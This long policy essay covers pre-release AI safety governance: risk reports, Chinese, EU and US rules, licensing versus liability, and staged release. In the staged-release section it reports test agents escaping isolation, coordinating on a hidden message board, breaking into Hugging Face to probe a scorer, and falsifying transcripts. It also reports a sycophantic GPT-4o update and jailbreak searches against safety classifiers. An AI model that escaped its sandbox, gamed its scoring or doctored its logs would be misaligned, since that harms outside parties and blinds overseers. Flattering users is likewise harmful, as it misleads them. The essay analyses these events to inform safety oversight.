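Risk reports can also cover models that a company has no plans to release, such as Anthropic's internal "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's August report described events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which thezvi considers a long delay at the current pace of AI development. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, points out that the report set out a formal model for misalignment but treated automated research and weapons less formally.

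### Whether to believe the result

Critics of safety cases worry that the people who write them argue towards the answer they want. A developer usually writes its case when it already hopes to release the model or has already released it. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial version of Anthropic's risk report, they found the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company used almost the same words four months later for a more capable model. The risk may have stayed about the same, but a label this broad could also cover a large change.

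The best reply is that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. METR could identify the section that fell short, which it could not have done if Anthropic had published only its ratings. Anthropic also raised one of its own ratings and disclosed an embarrassing failure. This reply works for the claims in the argument, but critics will find it harder to notice a scenario missing from it. A second team with its own access would be more likely to find one.

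The opposite worry about numbers is that a figure such as £14.4 million looks more certain than it is. Murray and colleagues respond that exact figures let experts find out where they disagree, and that later events can prove the figures wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. This argument is convincing as long as the range is published with the figure. In the fraud example, a limit of £100 million would be above the whole range, so the system would pass. A limit of £15 million would fall in the middle of the range, so the estimate could not settle whether the system passes. Researchers would still know to study the number of attempts next, because it accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty about AI's effect.

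METR reviewed even Anthropic's trial report, so the remaining complaint, that nobody independent checks these judgements, was never quite true of Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. But those reviewers worked mainly from what the company chose to share.

Two announcements in late 2026 went further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes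 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People working inside a company are much more likely to notice, before a release, that a filter is switched off or that a survey question was badly worded. The arrangements do less to ensure that the company acts on what they find. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government that can order the bank to change. If METR publishes a critical report, the company can still release the model.

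## What the law requires before release

Only a government can forbid a release or fine a company for one. AI laws differ mainly in what they specify in advance. Some require a measurable result, such as acceptable answers to 90% of test questions. Others require a process, such as setting a pass mark before testing, but let the developer choose the mark. The least demanding laws require only disclosure, meaning the developer must publish or report what it does. Most laws combine these duties, so the table shows the duty in each law that matters most to the release decision.

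| Rules | Main duty | Who chooses the pass mark | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard for generative AI services | Result | Standards bodies | The provider or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Process | The provider | Often the provider; an outside body for some systems |
| EU Code of Practice, most advanced general-purpose models | Process | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators |
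| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | The developer | No public authority |
| US federal hacking tests | None (voluntary) | Not public | US authorities, if the company agrees |

### China's test questions

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public generally has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The pass marks for these services first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has the same pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies that have to meet the standard helped draft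 it.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering 17 of the risks | At least 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

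The 31 risks range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to gender discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical content. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail. The two refusal tests limit opposite errors, as the sensitivity and specificity goals did in the IDx-DR trial.

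These figures do not all have the same force. In the national standard, the 90% figure is a requirement in the main text, but the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but gives no rate. The 2024 document included the refusal rates in its assessment requirements.

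The provider writes the questions and can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. Under TC260's document, the company's legal representative, its safety manager and its legal compliance manager sign an in-house report. They may conclude that the service only "partially" meets the requirements if they explain each failure. Missing the 90% mark therefore doesn't automatically prevent a release, and the regulator has to decide what to do.

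Bit Wise describes what happens next in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in mid-2024. The company gives test accounts to the authorities, who try the model before launch, focusing on political and other forbidden content. If the authorities are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. No company formally fails, and the government publishes only the successful filings. The lawyers said the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing, so it may work differently now.

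By the end of March 2025, 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, had completed filing, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The regulator added 133 services in September and October, more than two a day. At that pace, few can have received months of expert testing.

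### What a Chinese pass shows

The test has bigger weaknesses than sampling error. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the rate for the whole question bank is probably within two percentage points of 90%. But a pass gives much less evidence about whether the questions cover the right dangers, and none about how often users will ask them.

A single overall pass mark can also hide a complete failure on one risk. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions in the bank need to be about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all 20 could still score about 99%. Setting a pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though it would require far more than 20 questions per risk.

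Providers must update the question bank at least once a month, which makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising old questions. But providers also choose the new questions and have an incentive to pick easy ones. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If the final assessment uses the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned them.

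Results from outside researchers suggest that refusing 95% of risky questions, the standard's threshold, means little until someone has seen the questions. In *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a set of Chinese safety tests, the best model refused only about 70% of the risky questions. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 32% of questions in the discrimination category. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's public service should have failed, because the researchers used their own questions and tested the model, which may differ from the version in the filed service.

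TC260's document gives the least attention to the most severe dangers. It cautions providers about AI that may deceive people or copy itself, and about the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for any of these. A service could pass every test in the document and still be good at helping hackers.

A fixed number still has advantages, because every provider knows the minimum before testing and a regulator can repeat the test with its own questions. If the CAC does this during its inspections, it corrects much of the bias in the provider's choice of questions, but it does not publish what it tests. CSET, which translated the national standard, also considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

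### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their intended purpose. Providers therefore have a legal duty not to lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

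Article 9 of the Act lets a company choose the thresholds its system must meet, provided they are set before testing and are "appropriate" to the purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It might require the software to agree with experienced recruiters on at least 85% of applications, and allow its recommendation rates for equally qualified men and women to differ by at most three percentage points. A competitor might choose 75% and six points, and both could comply. An inspector can easily check whether a company wrote down its thresholds before the test, but the Act gives no number for judging whether they were strict enough.

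Article 15 has the same gap. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A buyer can then compare one system's 85% with another's 75%, if both companies measured accuracy the same way.

Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, the provider does the assessment itself. Biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside body.

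What the law requires depends largely on the purpose the provider states. A chatbot sold for diagnosing patients would probably count as a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot might not, even if it gives the same patients the same answers.

### The missing standards and the new dates

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something engineers can check. In an account published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission says it asks the European standards organisations for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. According to the Commission's request for AI standards, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that meets a cited standard also meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

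The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that it gained legal effect on 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17, on quality management. The standard tells a company how to organise its work but sets no minimum accuracy figure for a hiring program. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite still in development.

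Later standards may also set no numerical minimums. Article 15 covers both software that marks exams and software that controls power grids, and no single accuracy level could suit both. A standard is more likely to specify how to measure accuracy than how accurate a system must be. That would still be progress, because it would make providers' declared figures comparable.

The duties will apply later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

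The duties were delayed partly because companies could not be expected to follow standards that did not exist. The delay also gives a provider with a doubtful product a reason to launch it early, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

Standards can carry so much legal weight that it matters who writes them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the organisations that write them. A company can strongly influence the rules it must meet by sending engineers to the committee that drafts them. This is hard to avoid because those engineers often know the technology best, but outsiders can more easily spot a weakened requirement if they can follow the drafting.

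### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, and the most advanced of them must also meet duties on "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from a model's most powerful abilities. Developers can use the Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding, so a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

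According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the developer identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for them, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the results with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold the model, or restrict or withdraw it if it is already released, until it has added protections and repeated the assessment.

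The acceptance criteria must include a safety margin and measurable tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. Suppose a developer defines a tier as the ability to complete 50% of the tasks in a simulated network attack. If its tests can be wrong by ten percentage points, and it expects users to raise the score by another five with better tools, a sensible margin would be 15 points, and the developer would treat the tier as reached at 35%. A model that scored 38% would then need the protections for that tier, even though its score is below 50%.

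This resembles the companies' own frameworks, and the developer still chooses the tiers, the margin and the level of risk it accepts, but a public authority can question those choices. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also report the results of their assessments and normally give independent evaluators access to the model. Under the measurability requirement, the AI Office could also ask OpenAI, for instance, how many systems count as "many" in its definition of Critical cyber ability.

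The Code also names some risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. A company that drops persuasion from its own framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, must still assess manipulation if it has signed the Code.

A process can also fail because nobody inside the company is responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code that assigns four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. Separating these roles means, for example, that the manager who wants to launch a model does not also certify that its filters are on. The Code requires the company to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power.

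The AI Office does not approve models before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Code's strictness in practice will depend on whether the Commission ever rejects a developer's acceptance criteria as too lenient.

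### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections they apply, and how they use the results when deciding whether to release it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack.

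When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved in it. It has to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the published framework.

SB 53 sets no maximum risk, and no official has to approve a release. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, but can be fined for falling short of a demanding one. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

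The law makes company promises more reliable. Before the law, a developer could quietly ignore its own framework and suffer only embarrassment. Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies, as SaferAI did with twelve frameworks. The $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent, though, because it is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that the main duties cover.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was stricter than SB 53. It forbade developers to release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. The final law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, creates a state office to oversee developers and requires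 them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Under the discarded ban, unlike the rest of the law, a developer could have published an honest report, followed its framework exactly and still broken the law if a court later found the risk unreasonable. Critics could fairly object that nobody knew what probability of 100 deaths counted as unreasonable. Courts apply the same word to doctors and drivers, whose duties were also vague until judges had decided many cases, but a society cannot safely wait for many catastrophes to clarify developers' duties.

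### The US hacking tests and who goes first

The US federal government has no general requirement that developers test a model before release. In June 2026 President Trump told officials to design tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on 3 August that the details had been settled. Participation is voluntary, and the White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September.

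Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to handle them, and some tasks might describe real weaknesses. But the government could publish which abilities it tests, what level causes concern and what happens when a model reaches that level, without revealing any tasks. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests include a minimum, or whether a company that "completed" them did well.

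The tests have also affected other governments' access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when the article appeared, three days after they released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

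AISI has since regained access and tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But it has no legal right to any of these models before release, so its access depends on the companies and, apparently, on the White House.

The order of testing matters because release dates are often close. If a company releases a model as soon as the American tests end, British testers can find a flaw only after the public has the model. A second team is valuable even if it is no better than the first. If each team would find 60% of serious weaknesses, one team alone would miss 40%, while two teams working independently would both miss only 16%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real teams use similar methods, but if the second team tests after release, its findings come too late to affect the release decision.

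### The case for licensing

Under licensing, a developer may not release a system until a public authority has approved it. China comes closest to this for general-purpose AI, although experts disagree about whether its system qualifies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes it as licensing. Bit Wise quotes one scholar, Matt Sheehan, who agrees because regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. It also quotes another, Angela Zhang, who reports lawyers' view that companies now only have to register. Since the authorities can test a model and keep it offline, the system works in practice like a licence for public services.

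The best argument for licensing is that some harms can't be repaired afterwards. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. The threat of a lawsuit can't solve this, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

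Three further premises are needed before this becomes a case for licensing:

1. A test before release can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones well enough.
2. The authority has the skill, access and independence to use the test properly.
3. The harm prevented is worth more than the benefits lost to delay and mistaken refusals.

The accuracy of the test affects whether a licence prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and the authority's test blocks 4 of them but also 19 of the 95 safe ones. If each dangerous model would have caused $10 billion of damage and each mistaken refusal costs $500 million, the licence prevents $40 billion of harm at a cost of $9.5 billion. If each dangerous model would have caused only $1 billion of damage, the licence prevents $4 billion of harm, which is less than it costs.

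Licensing is therefore easiest to justify for the worst harms. But a test before release can rarely rule those out, and official approval might make people trust a system more than the evidence deserves. Supporters can reply that a licence doesn't need a perfect test, because the authority could demand a safety case and refuse approval when the argument is weak, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is a good reply, but the result then depends heavily on the authority's judgement, and so on whether it can hire people who understand the systems as well as the developer's staff do.

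China's experience is only modest evidence for or against licensing AI systems. More than 1,200 successful filings show that approval before launch need not stop an industry from growing. But the authorities have concentrated on political and social content, so there is little evidence on whether licensing can prevent a catastrophe.

A licence that applies only at release would also take effect too late to stop some harms, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. To prevent such incidents, a licence would have to cover how a company tests its models or runs them internally.

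### The case for liability

Under liability, a developer may release a system without permission but must pay for the harm it causes. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the classic comparison of liability and safety regulation. Liability tends to work better when companies know more than the regulator about their products' risks and the cost of reducing them. It works less well when a company could not pay for the harm or is unlikely to be sued.

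Developers do usually know more than regulators. Suppose a medical chatbot's advice injures ten people a year and courts award each of them £1 million. A filter that prevents half of those injuries saves the developer £5 million a year, so the developer has a reason to install it if it costs less than that. No official has to define dangerous advice in advance, choose a pass mark or write 2,000 questions. The developer also has a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has thought of, since it will have to pay for the injuries they cause, and to keep improving after it has met any official minimum.

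This works only if victims sue and can win. If just one injured patient in five sues, the filter saves the developer £1 million a year instead of £5 million, and the developer will reject many filters that are worth their cost. A patient has to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong, that they acted on it and that the advice caused the injury. A saved conversation helps prove the first two. A person hurt in a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the developer can argue that the attacker was to blame.

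The law can reduce some of these obstacles. A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The court presumes a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence or the product breaks mandatory safety rules. The AI Act's duties could therefore matter in court even when no regulator enforces them.

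Catastrophes are the hardest problem for liability, and its supporters have two main answers. One is compulsory insurance, which would make money available and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. The insurer would have to estimate the risk before release from the same weak evidence as a licensing authority, with its own money at stake. The other, proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable harm. If an AI agent shut down one hospital's network and could easily have shut down a hundred, the developer would pay for more than the damage at that one hospital. This could deter recklessness before a disaster, but only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how close it came to being a disaster.

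Whether liability or approval before release works better therefore depends on the harm. Liability suits the medical chatbot fairly well, because the injuries it causes are limited, leave a record and occur often enough to reveal a pattern. It works poorly for a biological attack, because the damage could exceed the developer's whole value and investigators might never trace the attack to a model. For that kind of harm, the case for approval before release is stronger, even though the tests are weak.

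A government can require a licence before release and also let people sue over harm afterwards, but it then has to decide whether the licence protects the developer in court. If it does, the developer has little reason to exceed the official minimum or to report a hazard that the authority missed. If it doesn't, a company that followed every instruction may still have to pay damages, which is harsher but gives it a reason to keep looking for dangers after the regulator has stopped.

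## Staged release as a further test

A developer can keep looking for dangers while it releases a system in stages. It gives access to increasingly large groups and decides after each stage whether to continue, stop or go back. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. It adds that serious research on social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

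Delaying a release differs from staging it. If a developer finishes a medical chatbot in March and releases it to everybody in June, it gains three months for testing but learns nothing from patients in that time. Anthropic's pauses of November 2026 were delays of this kind. Permanently restricting the chatbot to hospitals is also different from staging its release, because the hospitals' experience does not lead to a decision about whether to release it to the public.

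A stage of a release is a safety test only if its results can change the next decision. Some releases are staged for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the company brought Fable 5 to its subscribers in stages because it expected heavy demand and might run short of computing capacity.

### What each stage can reveal

Usually the developer's own staff use the system first, followed by chosen testers, a small share of ordinary users, and finally everyone. The number of conversations limits how rare a failure each stage can reveal. By the rule of three, a failure that happens once in n/3 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in n conversations. The last two columns of the table use the example of an invented fault that makes a medical chatbot give a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations.

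| Stage | Conversations | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing | Chance that the invented fault appears | Expected dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and chosen testers | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 10% | 0.1 |
| A small share of users | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 1 in 33 million | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

A developer that went straight from chosen testers to everyone would probably not know about the fault, and up to 1,000 people could get the dangerous answer before anyone traced the cause. With the middle stage, about ten people would get it. But the middle stage helps only if people notice failures and report them. If they report one failure in 100, the developer learns of no more failures from a million conversations than it would from 10,000 with perfect reporting.

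The number of conversations also doesn't measure how long people have used the model. A popular service can run a million conversations through a new model in a day, but a user who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot's approval won't show harm that soon.

The argument for relying on a staged release has four premises:

1. Early users resemble later ones.
2. The harm at each stage is small and reversible.
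3. Somebody notices the warning signs.
4. Somebody stops the release when the signs appear.

### Early users and GPT-2

Chosen testers are seldom typical of the public. Suppose parents asking about a child account for 0.5% of the testers' conversations with the medical chatbot but 10% of the public's. Only 50 of the 10,000 test conversations would then concern children. Even if all 50 went well, the failure rate for such questions could be as high as 6%. Releasing the chatbot to a random share of ordinary users avoids this problem, but it exposes people to risks they did not volunteer for.

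Someone other than the developer could also choose the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The board could pick testers with a wider range of uses, and they would have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. Even so, according to the paper, a staged release may not reveal every use.

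The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by groups of users. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company watched for this by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and they discussed it less by mid-May. A few had explicit plans, but OpenAI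 found no direct misuse on the forums it could read.

Outside partners studied the larger versions before their release. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news articles picked from the models' best output. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, a rate similar to that for real New York Times articles. In a follow-up study without hand-picking, the last increase in size made less difference than the one before it. This gave OpenAI some reason to expect that releasing the largest version would add little danger.

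The monitoring worked best on the people OpenAI had least reason to fear. Solaiman and colleagues thought that states and other skilled, well-funded groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but acknowledged that such groups are notoriously hard to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The nine months of staged release therefore provided fair evidence that amateurs were doing little harm with the smaller versions, but weak evidence about what a government would do with the largest.

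OpenAI would have achieved little by waiting longer, because others had worked out how to build similar models. One group had published its own, partly to show that it could be done.

### Harm before any release

Internal use is the safest stage for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, because it involves the fewest people. But an AI agent that can reach the internet can do serious damage before it has any outside users.

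In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have in order to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that the company never intended to release.

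Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were mistakenly impossible to solve, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

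They were trying to get around a check they wrongly believed the scorer would make. OpenAI concluded that the effort did not improve their scores.

METR's findings mostly concern a single week. Its researchers did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also had to give much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, because there were more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

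Some of the harm was reversible, since a company can replace stolen passwords. But agents also copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

OpenAI was also slow to understand the warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp its importance, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI's own alarm led to an investigation only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so a developer cannot fully rely on records that its agents can change.

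The internal stage exposed a serious hazard before any customer had the model, which a defender of staged release could count as a success. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring. But much of the harm fell on an outside company that had never agreed to take part. Developers should therefore set a minimum for internal use as well, and widen an agent's access to other computers in stages, as they do with its number of users.

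For example, a developer might require 3,000 test runs in a sealed network with no escape attempts before connecting any agent to the outside. That would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of escape attempts at one per 1,000 runs. That limit could still understate the danger of running 1,200 agents at once, because they do not fail independently. Once one agent had set up the message board, others found it and used what they learned there.

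### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had been through the usual earlier steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well.

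The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the fault improved the results. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company suspects that training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI acted quickly once the fault was clear, which it was by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But by then everyone had the update. OpenAI could have stopped the update earlier, after the trial, but the only evidence against it then was a few experts' unease, while the evidence in favour was quantitative.

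OpenAI describes that decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. With a staged release, the company could instead have kept the update with the small group while someone worked out what the experts had noticed and designed a test for it.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. This is sensible, but testers probably have vague doubts about most new versions, and the company cannot delay a launch for all of them. For faults that people can count, a stopping rule written in advance leaves less room for argument.

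Suppose doctors read 6,000 conversations, chosen at random from those of the medical chatbot's first public users, and the developer must stop the release if three or more contain dangerous advice. If the chatbot gives such advice once in 1,000 conversations, the developer will stop the release 94% of the time. If it does so once in 10,000, the developer will stop the release only about 2% of the time. Developers need the experts as well as the rule, because no such rule would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody was counting.

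Stopping a release late also leaves fewer ways to repair the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that developers have to correct a deployed model quickly, which rules out retraining it from scratch. OpenAI could go back to an older version that users already knew, but the developer of a new product would have to switch it off or leave the fault in place while working on a repair.

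### One model with two kinds of access

A developer can also give different groups different versions of a system, as Anthropic did with the model behind Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to about 50 partners so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

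Anthropic then released a successor as two products. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and used classifiers to catch risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and it was available only to a small group of approved users. The arrangement continues with version 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access through verification programmes.

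This combines a staged release with a restriction. The public got the model's general abilities a few months after the first partners did, once Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough. Only approved groups can use its most dangerous abilities without restriction, and that may not change. Compared with one set of rules for everyone, this lets defenders use a dangerous ability to repair software before attackers can easily get it.

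The staged release is an incomplete test, however. Anthropic chose the early partners because they were unlikely to misuse the model, so their good conduct is poor evidence about how criminals will behave. The partners can show what the model is able to do and whether it takes harmful actions on its own, but not whether Fable's classifiers work, because the classifiers matter most when someone is trying to get around them.

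Anthropic tested the classifiers separately. In an external bug bounty, people spent more than 1,000 hours searching for a universal jailbreak without finding one. By the rule of three, searchers of that skill would need at least 330 hours on average to find one. That is a strong result against one attacker but a weaker one against the public as a whole. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every jailbreak and aims to make jailbreaking slow enough to detect. It keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

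### Why nobody can recall published weights

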